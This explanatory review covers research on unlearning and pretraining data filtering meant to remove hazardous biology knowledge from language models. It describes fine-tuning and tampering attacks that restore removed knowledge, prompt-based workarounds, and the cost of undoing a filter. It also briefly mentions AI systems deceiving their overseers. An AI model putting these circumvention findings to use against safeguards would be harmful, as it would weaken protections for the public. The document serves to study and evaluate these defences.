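Nobody can calculate how much information unlearning leaves in a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by reteaching the model some of the removed facts and checking whether the others came back. Some WMDP questions rely on the same information, so learning one answer could give away another. They made a version without such overlaps and added other sets, including one on the years of historical events. For every method they tested on Llama 3, including RMU, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy. Facts that they had taught the model shortly before unlearning seemed harder to recover than facts from pretraining. Benchmarks of made-up facts may therefore overstate how well a method removes real hazardous knowledge.

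The broadest comparison came in February 2025 from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Their affiliations include the University of Maryland, MIT, MATS, UK AISI and Oxford. Gandikota and Rosati joined them, so two of the builders helped to test their own methods. The team trained models with eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions of each as training went on, and tried 11 kinds of attack on them. They ranked the methods with a single score:

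$$S = \frac{\big[\text{WMDP}_{\text{before}} - \text{WMDP}_{\text{after}}\big] - \big[\text{utility}_{\text{before}} - \text{utility}_{\text{after}}\big]}{\text{WMDP}_{\text{before}} - \text{WMDP}_{\text{chance}}}$$

A score of 1 means the model only guesses on the hazardous questions and is as useful as before. The untouched model scores 0. Utility combines two multiple-choice exams with MT-Bench, a test of written conversation. The table shows results for RMU and the three methods described above that the team included, all on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

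| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning (%) | After the most effective tampering (%) | General knowledge (MMLU, %) | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning could undo the leading methods within 16 steps. ELM had one of the best unlearning scores (0.95), but the knowledge it removed came back completely. TAR resisted far better than the other methods, but its models could barely write a coherent answer. Tamirisa and colleagues had used multiple-choice questions to measure how much erasing hazardous knowledge damaged a model. A model can answer such questions without composing a sentence, so their results did not show how bad the damage was.

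Che and colleagues also found that a model's resistance to tampering helps predict how well it resists new kinds of jailbreak. Tampering tests are therefore useful even to companies that never release their models. The researchers noted that Meta had not reported any such tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3 for anyone to modify.

A shared comparison also helps because builders get very different results when they run each other's methods. A new method can look much better than RMU simply because its builders ran RMU badly. On the same Llama-3 model, RMU lowered the biology score to 26% for Che and colleagues, 31% for Tamirisa and colleagues, and only 46% for Gandikota and colleagues. Li and colleagues had not published settings for that model, so each team had to choose its own, which probably explains much of the gap.

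### Results from 2026

By October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues could cite these tests as established evidence that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restore unlearned abilities at negligible cost. Researchers have still kept producing new methods. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports scores close to chance on WMDP with less damage to general knowledge than more aggressive methods cause. But RMU had already brought Zephyr-7B's score close to chance in 2024, and later tests have shown that such a score is little guarantee that the knowledge can't be recovered. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) argues that a low WMDP score alone is also weak evidence of selective forgetting, because a method may achieve it by damaging the model's general abilities.

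*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) introduces an addition to existing unlearning methods that lowered both biology and cybersecurity scores after relearning. The paper also tests the wide-valley approach from Sijia Liu's group, which produced small, inconsistent gains, often with some loss of general ability.

The least encouraging results come from Rosati and a new team at Dalhousie. Their paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), compared ten earlier defences on a Llama-3.1 model, including RMU, ELM, TAR, the wide-valley method and Rosati's own RepNoise. Ordinary fine-tuning defeated all of them. The filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* lasted longest, but it too eventually relearned the hazardous knowledge.

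The team also proposed a defence, SpecDef, that alters a few layers so that the model answers as before but further training breaks down. Applying it to a model with 20 billion parameters took under 15 seconds. They then proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it, though doing so makes the model proportionately larger. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend SpecDef for preventing accidental misuse, and say that protection against skilled attackers will need a different principle. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly relays a warning that tests may overstate the strength of durable defences.

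### Doubts about the goal itself

A better method could, in principle, fix every problem the testers found, but some critics argue that even perfect unlearning would not achieve what policymakers expect of it.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) brought together computer scientists and lawyers from the GenLaw Center, Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Stanford, Cornell and many other institutions. One of them, David Bau, was also an author of ELM. The paper distinguishes removing the influence of particular training data from suppressing particular kinds of output, two aims that people often confuse. A developer can remove the influence of a specific paper on designing viruses by retraining the model without it. But a model may draw on many sources to work out how to synthesize a toxic molecule, and no one can say exactly which texts to remove.

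They describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it can do:

- Suppressing an output leaves the underlying data's influence in the model.
- Removing data does not stop a model from producing something similar. CommonCanvas, an image model, can still draw Mickey Mouse although its makers left out copyrighted pictures of him, because he appears in people's own photographs.
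- A model's parameters do not settle what it will say, since a user can put missing information in the prompt and let the model reason from it.
- Harmless outputs can serve harmful purposes, which no change to a model can prevent.
- Unlearning one thing tends to damage others.

The Mickey Mouse example counts against data filtering as much as against unlearning, because a model can learn the knowledge from material that the filter doesn't remove.

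In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez, Fu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to weapons, arguing that a model could rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge it has kept. After losing one way of making a chemical, for instance, it might work out another. Unlearning can also interfere with other safety measures. The researchers consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a request to delete someone's personal data names the specific items to remove. The team came from Oxford, UK AISI, MIT, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and elsewhere, and three members (Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal) also worked on the comparison with Che.

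How much these objections matter depends on the purpose of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues are mainly concerned with legal duties, where nearly complete removal may still be a failure. Partial removal is more useful for preventing misuse. A company that runs its own model can add unlearning to its filters and refusals, which gives an attacker one more obstacle to get past. For open-weight models, the testers' results are the more serious problem because the obstacle is so easy to remove. The possibility that a model will rebuild lost knowledge remains largely unmeasured. It should become more of a concern as models get better at reasoning, and an experiment on Zephyr-7B would reveal little about it.

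### How the fellowships work

Some of this research came from programmes that match people with an experienced researcher for a few months. MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, runs 12-week cohorts in Berkeley, California, and selected fellows can continue for another six to 12 months in London. On its page for the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues, MATS lists one of the authors, Annah Dombrowski, as a fellow. Deeb, Che and Casper give MATS as an affiliation.

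The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England, is slightly shorter, at ten weeks. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, fellows work on a research project and receive £10,000, a mentor, help managing the project, and support with visas, travel and meals. The next round runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027, with tracks in governance, technical governance and technical safety. The previous winter's round was eight weeks, according to the listing *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*. ERA offers its best fellows funded full-time extensions of six months or more. Its main link to removing hazardous knowledge is Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*. The paper acknowledges that ERA gave O'Brien partial financial support.

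Fellows don't need to know anyone in the field beforehand, and a mentor can suggest a question that fits the time available. Testing unlearning methods fits well because a small team can assemble what it needs in a few months. Deeb and Roger, for example, needed open-weight models, published methods and a carefully made set of questions. Both MATS-linked papers that followed WMDP tested other people's methods, although two papers are too few to show a pattern.

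### Fast, fairly independent and hard to sustain

These small groups work quickly. Łucki and colleagues published their tests six months after WMDP appeared, and Deeb and Roger followed a month later. Researchers therefore knew that RMU mostly hid knowledge before many developers could have started relying on the method. Neither team included anyone from the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI, and neither had a method of its own to promote.

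Independence is more limited across the field as a whole because the field is small. People who build unlearning methods also sit on teams that test them, and the same few people write both the critiques and the experiments. This has not made the evaluations lenient so far. Gandikota and Rosati co-authored results showing that their own methods failed. The overlap may even have helped, since the people who built a method are the least likely to run it badly. But groups in such a small field can also share blind spots. Nearly all of them measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, which has the longest-answer flaw, and few tested models larger than about eight billion parameters.

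Testing only on small models is a serious limitation. Gandikota and colleagues saw their method behave differently on large models, so results from a model like Zephyr-7B may not carry over. Small groups specialize in unlearning partly because it is cheap, but by 2026 their own tests suggested that filtering, which is expensive, was the better approach.

Ten or 12 weeks is also a short time to find out whether a safeguard lasts. Tamirisa and colleagues kept adding attacks as they found ones that broke earlier versions of TAR, and other teams established how badly the method damaged a model's writing. That kind of follow-up requires people who stay in the field. Rosati could retest RepNoise almost two years later because he was still at Dalhousie and still working on the problem. A fellow whose funding ends after one paper may not have that chance unless they win an extension. ERA has opened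 its next round to "aspiring researchers", but it says in the same call that only a handful of mentors and organizations work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. More stipends would bring in more beginners without increasing the number of people who can supervise them.

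## The EleutherAI, UK AI Security Institute and Oxford filtering study

EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance*, a study of pretraining data filtering, in August 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Unlike unlearning research, which can start from an existing model, studying filtering requires training at least two models from scratch, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Few organizations outside the large AI companies can do that. The filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than unlearned models had in earlier tests, but they still used dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

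### From a chat server to a research institute

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord chat server. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had not released for download. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper on the group's approach to open science. They wanted such a model to be available to the public and its dangers to be open to study. They released a large training corpus, the Pile, at the end of 2020, followed by a series of models. One of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, was for a time the largest open-source language model.

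Most contributors did this work in their spare time, and the group's leaders decided they could not keep it up alongside 40-hour jobs. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute. The NonProfit Times said the change would let more than 20 contributors work on research full time. EleutherAI now has 15 full-time and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

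By 2023 other organizations were also releasing capable models, so EleutherAI turned from supplying models to studying how they learn. That year it released its Pythia models with copies saved throughout training and a record of the order of the training data. Researchers could use these to examine how a model changed as it was trained on particular texts, which they can't do when only the finished model is released.

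This experience helps explain how such a small nonprofit could run the filtering experiment. EleutherAI already had its own training software, GPT-NeoX, and reused the design of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. It also had donated GPUs for developing the filters and a $476,000 computing contract for training. O'Brien and colleagues hope that falling GPU prices and better tools will encourage more researchers outside companies to study pretraining.

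EleutherAI also had an interest in the outcome. It exists largely to give people access to AI models, and the risk of misuse is one of the main arguments against releasing them. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues complain that most safeguards for open models are adapted from methods for models that stay on a company's servers, and that users can remove them by fine-tuning, even by accident. A safeguard that still works after release would strengthen the case for open models, which is a reason to examine the favourable results closely, although the team also published the experiments that went badly.

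### Dividing the work

Unlike the WMDP paper, *Deep Ignorance* includes a contribution statement. Stella Biderman, who has helped run EleutherAI since it became a nonprofit, had the original idea. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and pretraining. His work on the flaws in WMDP's biology questions led to the two repaired versions. Stephen Casper of UK AISI led the attacks and the experiments with rival safeguards. O'Brien and Casper wrote much of the paper and share first authorship.

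Quentin Anthony of EleutherAI and four UK AISI researchers (Tomek Korbak, Robert Kirk, Xander Davies and Ishan Mishra) helped with technical work, logistics and writing. Biderman advised the project with Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal of UK AISI. Seven of the ten authors list UK AISI as an affiliation, and three list EleutherAI. Oxford's separate contribution is hard to identify because its two authors, Davies and Gal, also list UK AISI.

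O'Brien and colleagues thank Jai Patel for coordinating logistics between the two main partners, and Iman Syed for help with the computing for the attacks, which ran on a different cluster from the pretraining.

Because of this split, one person built the filter and another led the attacks. They were co-authors and would share the credit for a good result, so this was not an outside audit. But Casper was well placed to run the rival safeguards properly. He had already worked with Che on the large comparison of unlearning methods, and had published research on latent adversarial training, which one of the rivals uses. This experience made the comparison fairer, because unlearning researchers have often got poor results from other people's methods.

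### The filter

The main training corpus was a public collection of about 410 million English web documents. Running even a small classifier on all of them would have taken a lot of computing power, so the team began with a keyword search and used the classifier only on the documents the search flagged.

To make the list of keywords, the team gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 15,231 papers from the WMDP biology forget set. The model extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers compared with the forget set. This left 6,178 terms, and the search flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

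The list covers far more than weapons. A random sample of 100 terms in the paper includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly". In a test on labelled documents, the search found 98% of those with proxy knowledge, but when the test included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents the search flagged contained such knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too many documents to removing too few.

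The team made the classifier by training ModernBERT-Large, a small model for analysing text, on 198,184 examples. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but proxy knowledge on the web might also appear in a lecture or a news story. The team therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 flagged web documents that the larger Llama model had labelled.

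ModernBERT processes a long document in pieces and estimates the probability that each contains proxy knowledge. In its usual setting, the team removed a document if any piece scored above 0.0105, a probability of about 1%.

The team also calculated how much the filter added to the cost of training. They estimated the number of arithmetic operations needed to train one model as

$$C = 8.32 \, P D = 8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{22}$$

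where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 8.32 comes from measurements of their own training runs. The most expensive version of the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of that total. About half of this went on generating synthetic examples for the classifier, which a developer would need to do only once. The cost of filtering is therefore no serious obstacle for an organization that can already afford to train a model.

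### Training the models

The researchers first trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text. A final phase added another 50 billion tokens, half from the web and the rest mainly from scientific papers, Wikipedia and collections of questions and instructions. This phase contained more science than usual because the unfiltered model had to learn enough biology for the comparison to be informative.

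The paper concentrates on two filtered models:

- **Strong filter:** the team discarded every document that the keyword search flagged, which removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the final phase.
- **Weak filter:** the first phase was the same, but in the final phase the classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of the total.

For both models, the team filtered the first 500 billion tokens with a keyword search alone. The team also trained a model with the classifier reviewing flagged documents in both phases, and that model scored about as well.

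The filtered models trained on a little of their data twice to bring the total for every model to 550 billion tokens. All other settings were identical, so the data should account for any consistent difference in the models' knowledge.

These models are much weaker than commercial ones. The team stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, and used the rest of its computing budget for filtering experiments. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size. None of the models were trained to follow instructions as a chatbot does, and their output is often repetitive.

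### What the filtered models knew

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that teaches the model to shift its internal activity on hazardous text away from the original pattern while keeping its activity on harmless text unchanged. A second version adds latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted knowledge and the model learns to withstand the disturbance. The team left out TAR, the method that simulates attacks during training, because it needed a lot of compute, was difficult to run and made the model's writing worse.

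The table shows percentage scores from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's web page describing the models. The biology columns use the two repaired versions of the WMDP questions, one with the four options shown together and one with them hidden. Guessing would score 25% in biology.

| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
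|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 56.4 |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 30.0 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 58.0 |

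O'Brien and colleagues describe their best filtered models as close to random chance on WMDP, which is true only when the answer options are hidden. When the options are shown, the models still score 34% to 35%, so filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from real knowledge that the filter missed, and some from skill at multiple-choice tests, since the repair to WMDP removed only the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone.

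The filtered model evidently scored lower because it lacked knowledge, rather than because filtering had removed practice questions and left it unused to the multiple-choice format. To test this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, after removing any with flagged biology terms. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

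Filtering did little harm to general ability. The weak filter left MMLU almost unchanged, and the strong filter lowered it by 1.7 points. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Scores on it varied widely between versions of the models, and the extra multiple-choice practice alone raised them by eight to ten points, so the higher average is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text might affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect.

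A much lighter filter had a surprisingly large effect. For one model, the team raised the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, so that it removed only documents it rated more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge. This removed 0.94% of documents in the first phase and 2.02% in the final phase. The average of the two biology scores fell by 6.0 points, compared with 9.8 for the strong filter, which removed about nine times as many documents in the first phase. A more accurate filter could probably achieve most of the benefit while keeping far more of the harmless biology.

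### Attacks by fine-tuning

On ordinary questions, circuit breaking did better when the answer options were shown, and filtering did slightly better on average when they were hidden. The main advantage of filtering appeared when the team tampered with the models. They fine-tuned each model on the WMDP biology forget set for two passes, or about 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. They did this four times per model, twice adjusting all the parameters and twice using LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small number of added parameters.

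Every model's biology score rose. The models with circuit breaking soon matched the unfiltered model, while the filtered models still scored clearly below it at the end. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering resists tampering more than ten times as well as the best methods applied after training. The attacks were much longer than most earlier ones. Che and colleagues stopped at 16 steps and Tamirisa and colleagues at 500. Łucki and colleagues went up to 3,000, but with one example per step instead of 16.

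The test ran for only 10,000 steps, so it does not show when the filter would fail. The filter did eventually fail in the later comparison by Rosati and his team.

The team also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles to simulate the harmless fine-tuning that businesses routinely do. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the articles were not about biological threats. This may matter more in practice than the deliberate attacks, because a company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could remove circuit breaking without noticing, but would not accidentally teach a filtered model virology.

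The other attacks gave mixed results. Filtering did better than circuit breaking against an automated search for a prompt that draws out correct answers, but worse when the attacker put 16 solved questions in the prompt. Disturbing a filtered model's internal activity raised its score only when the answer options were shown. The team suspects this disturbance improves test-taking more than it uncovers knowledge. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted the full range of attacks better than either did alone.

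### What filtering could not do

A filtered model can still use hazardous information given to it in a prompt. To measure this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. A filtered model did little better than guessing on its own, but scored almost as well as the unfiltered model when its prompt included the abstract. Many AI systems can now search the web, so they could find the missing information and add it to the prompt themselves.

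O'Brien and colleagues answer that the model would add little, because someone with a search tool could find the same papers without it. This is only partly reassuring, because the model could explain a paper that the person found but didn't understand. The result is more useful to companies that keep their models on their own servers. They could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users. AE Studio's detachable modules serve the same purpose but store the knowledge inside the model.

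Circuit breaking made up for this weakness, since models with it did badly on the questions even when given the abstract. But fine-tuning can remove circuit breaking. When the team fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed. This is the most serious failure for the open-weight models the study was meant to protect, because an attacker who has downloaded one can easily do both.

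The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods, an idea that had worked in a small experiment at Anthropic. They had Claude rewrite the forget set in two ways and mixed the results into the data for the final phase of training. One version changed technical details in ways meant to escape a non-expert's notice. The other replaced the content with misapplied school-level biology, and its sample passage described anthrax as a virus with mitochondria.

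Neither version helped overall. The false documents slightly slowed relearning when the answer options were shown, but on the other tests they raised the models' biology scores more often than they lowered them. O'Brien and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training on text that sounded like biology, even if it was false, may have helped the models identify likely answers. Claude had also rewritten each document separately, so the documents contradicted one another and gave the models no consistent set of false claims to learn.

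Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. The team tested a filtered and an unfiltered model from that work, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better and was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. This explanation fits the results so far, though the comparison also involved smaller models and different training data.

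All the study's evidence about dangerous biology comes from multiple-choice questions given to models of one size. The researchers did not test whether a filtered model would be less useful to someone planning an attack, and their models follow instructions too poorly for such a test. They used WMDP's definition of which knowledge is too dangerous to keep, so they did not have to decide this themselves.

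### Fifty dollars and the right papers

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, including other UK AISI researchers, estimated that undoing the filter would cost about $50 in computing. The fine-tuning attacks had taken 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. The team took this to be the total for all four runs and allowed about ten GPU-hours for one full run, at $5 an hour.

The figures for pretraining support that reading. The formula for the cost of training, applied to an attack on 305 million tokens, gives

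$$8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.74 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. At the speed the GPUs had reached in pretraining, one of them would need just under nine hours.

But the $50 attack may not have fully restored the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues describe it as doing so, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one when the attack ended. This is little reassurance, since a run several times as long would still cost only a few hundred dollars. O'Brien and colleagues made much the same point in 2025, writing that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to continue for thousands.

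The researchers hope instead that the scarcity of good data will hinder attackers. Specialists selected the 24,453 papers used in the attack, and WMDP as a whole cost over $200,000 to build. From this, the researchers infer that assembling a suitable collection might require tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert time, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than proxy material.

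The $200,000 is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, because it also covered thousands of exam questions. The papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so an attacker would mainly need to know which ones to choose. A trained virologist might be able to choose them fairly quickly.

An experiment added to the conference version supports the argument better. The team fine-tuned the model on 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had rated most hazardous in the final training phase, instead of on the WMDP papers. With the same number of tokens, about 150 million, these documents restored less knowledge, especially when the answer options were hidden. A rough collection of relevant text is therefore less effective against the filter than a carefully chosen one. The WMDP papers were also unusually well suited to the attack, because the exam's questions were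 drawn from them. A real attacker would have no list of the papers that cover exactly what they need. However, O'Brien and colleagues caution that the rough collection would probably do better if the attacker had everything the filter had removed and not just a sample.

The two teams' views are closer than their figures. Maiwald and colleagues note that their estimate assumes a suitable dataset is already available, and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model. Both teams would expect filtering to do little to stop a capable group that includes biologists. It should be a bigger obstacle for someone who wants the model to supply the expertise, because that person is the least able to pick the right papers. Nobody has yet measured how hard it is to assemble a dataset good enough to undo the filter, so the size of that obstacle is unknown.

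### What the team released and withheld

EleutherAI has released 18 models from the project: the unfiltered one and 17 others with different filters or added safeguards. Most come with copies saved during training, up to 101 for a single model, so researchers can see when a model learns a piece of knowledge. The team also released its code for filtering and testing.

The collection also helps unlearning research by supplying the kind of filtered comparison model that Eldan and Russinovich could not afford to train. Researchers can now apply an unlearning method to EleutherAI's unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered model that is otherwise the same. The comparison is imperfect because the filters missed some proxy knowledge and removed much harmless text.

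O'Brien and colleagues considered the models safe to release because they are less capable than existing open-weight models, and because the project dealt only with proxy knowledge and introduced no new attacks. As a precaution, they withheld the dataset of filtered pretraining documents and blacked out passages about biological threats in the prompts printed in the paper.

Withholding the documents is consistent with the researchers' argument about data, since a sorted collection would save an attacker some of the work the researchers expect to be hardest. The protection is modest because the web corpus is public and the paper explains the method, so a determined person could recover many of the same documents with a similar search. The detailed explanation also lets other developers copy the filter and critics check it, which they can't do with filters that AI companies mention but don't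 describe.

The team has invited outsiders to look for attacks that its own tests missed. EleutherAI has continued to work on the subject and runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit.

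## Research by AI companies and their partners

EleutherAI and UK AISI had the resources to compare filtered and unfiltered models at only one main size, while a large AI company can train such models at many sizes. Since August 2025, Anthropic has contributed staff, fellows or computers to four studies of this kind, all on research models rather than the versions of Claude that customers use. Companies have published far less about what they filter out of the models they release.

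### Anthropic's filtering study

Chen and colleagues set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the data used to train Anthropic's models. They first compared six ways of detecting it. The method that needed the least computation searched each document for dangerous names on a list. One of those that needed the most used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check each document against a written policy. Another compared two models, one trained on harmful text, and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than the other did.

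The team had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so it had Claude write some. Claude answered ordinary science questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version of Claude that does not refuse answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. On this test, Sonnet with the written policy achieved an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

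Running Sonnet over the whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model instead. They also tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Sonnet, but it did worse. Models trained on the combined filter's output scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, even though Sonnet had scored highest in the classifier test. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. A good score on synthetic documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter works, and finding out whether it does requires pretraining a model.

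For the main result, the team pretrained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Both got the same number of documents, because the filtered set came from a larger initial pool. At the threshold the team chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues report a reduction of 33%, because a model that knows nothing would still get 25% right by guessing:

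$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The filter removed a third of the model's lead over random guessing. This is a sensible way to measure lost knowledge, but the figure doesn't show how little the unfiltered model knew. Because its lead was small, the result is also sensitive to small errors. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so if the two errors are independent, the reduction could plausibly be between about 28% and 39%.

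The filter did not significantly reduce performance on prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics were noisier, with small gains at some thresholds and losses at others. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning, or dangerous information in a prompt, would restore the lost ability, leaving both for future work. They also suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its overseers, which would extend the method from preventing misuse by people to preventing misbehaviour by models.

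### Filtering single tokens

Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, published their study of token-level filtering about five months later. Radford was first author on the paper about OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. One argument for filtering tokens is that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents. A filter that works on whole documents would have to discard a great deal of English to remove those phrases.

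Their method has two versions. In loss masking, the model reads medical words in the training text but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

Both versions need a label for every token, and people can't label billions of tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often have a recognizable meaning. They used Claude to identify the features related to medicine and kept about 600 after quality checks. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated at least one, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". The researchers then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels with less compute,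 and it reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web documents.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and reported that removal produced a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine at the largest size. To get this figure, they first plotted how well unfiltered models predicted medical text against the amount of computing used to train them. They then used the plot to find how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do as badly as the filtered one:

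$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computing used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical error}}$$

By the end of training, the filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents instead raised that fraction to about one-thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, which is encouraging for companies whose models are far larger than these.

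The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it seems to depend on extending the trend well below the smallest model in the study. The models spanned about two orders of magnitude in computing, and 7,000 is nearly four. Prediction error also overstates the effect of token filtering, because the filter acts directly on the predictions being scored. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on two medical exams, and the filtered models scored around chance.

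An attacker starts from a finished model that can already process and produce text, so the slowdown also does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computing. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as much as the one treated with RMU.

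The researchers also tested whether a model ignorant of a subject can recognize which questions to refuse, a common objection to filtering. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a company would struggle to teach one to discuss some medical topics and refuse others.

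### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A model can still learn hazardous knowledge from documents that a filter misses. Three linked projects, all of which Alex Cloud worked on, tried to solve this problem by controlling where in the model that knowledge is stored.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), working through MATS, proposed training a model so that text on chosen subjects mostly alters a chosen part of it. During training, a model predicts the next word, and its error determines the gradient, the set of suggested changes to the model's parameters. Their method blocks some of these changes depending on the text. To remove knowledge, they add spare neurons to a few layers, steer learning from the unwanted text into them, and delete them after training. A short round of further training then repairs some of the damage caused by the deletion.

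Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a very small model trained on children's stories, aiming to make it forget stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. Filtering was the most robust method when every such story was labelled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also did more harm to the model's performance on the stories it was meant to keep.

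The team attributes this to an effect they call absorption. Once the spare neurons have learned about forests from labelled text, they also help predict unlabelled stories about forests. The rest of the model then makes fewer errors on these stories and has less to learn from them. In another experiment, the researchers directed learning about the single word "California" to one position in the model's internal activity. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position, although the researchers had not directed them there.

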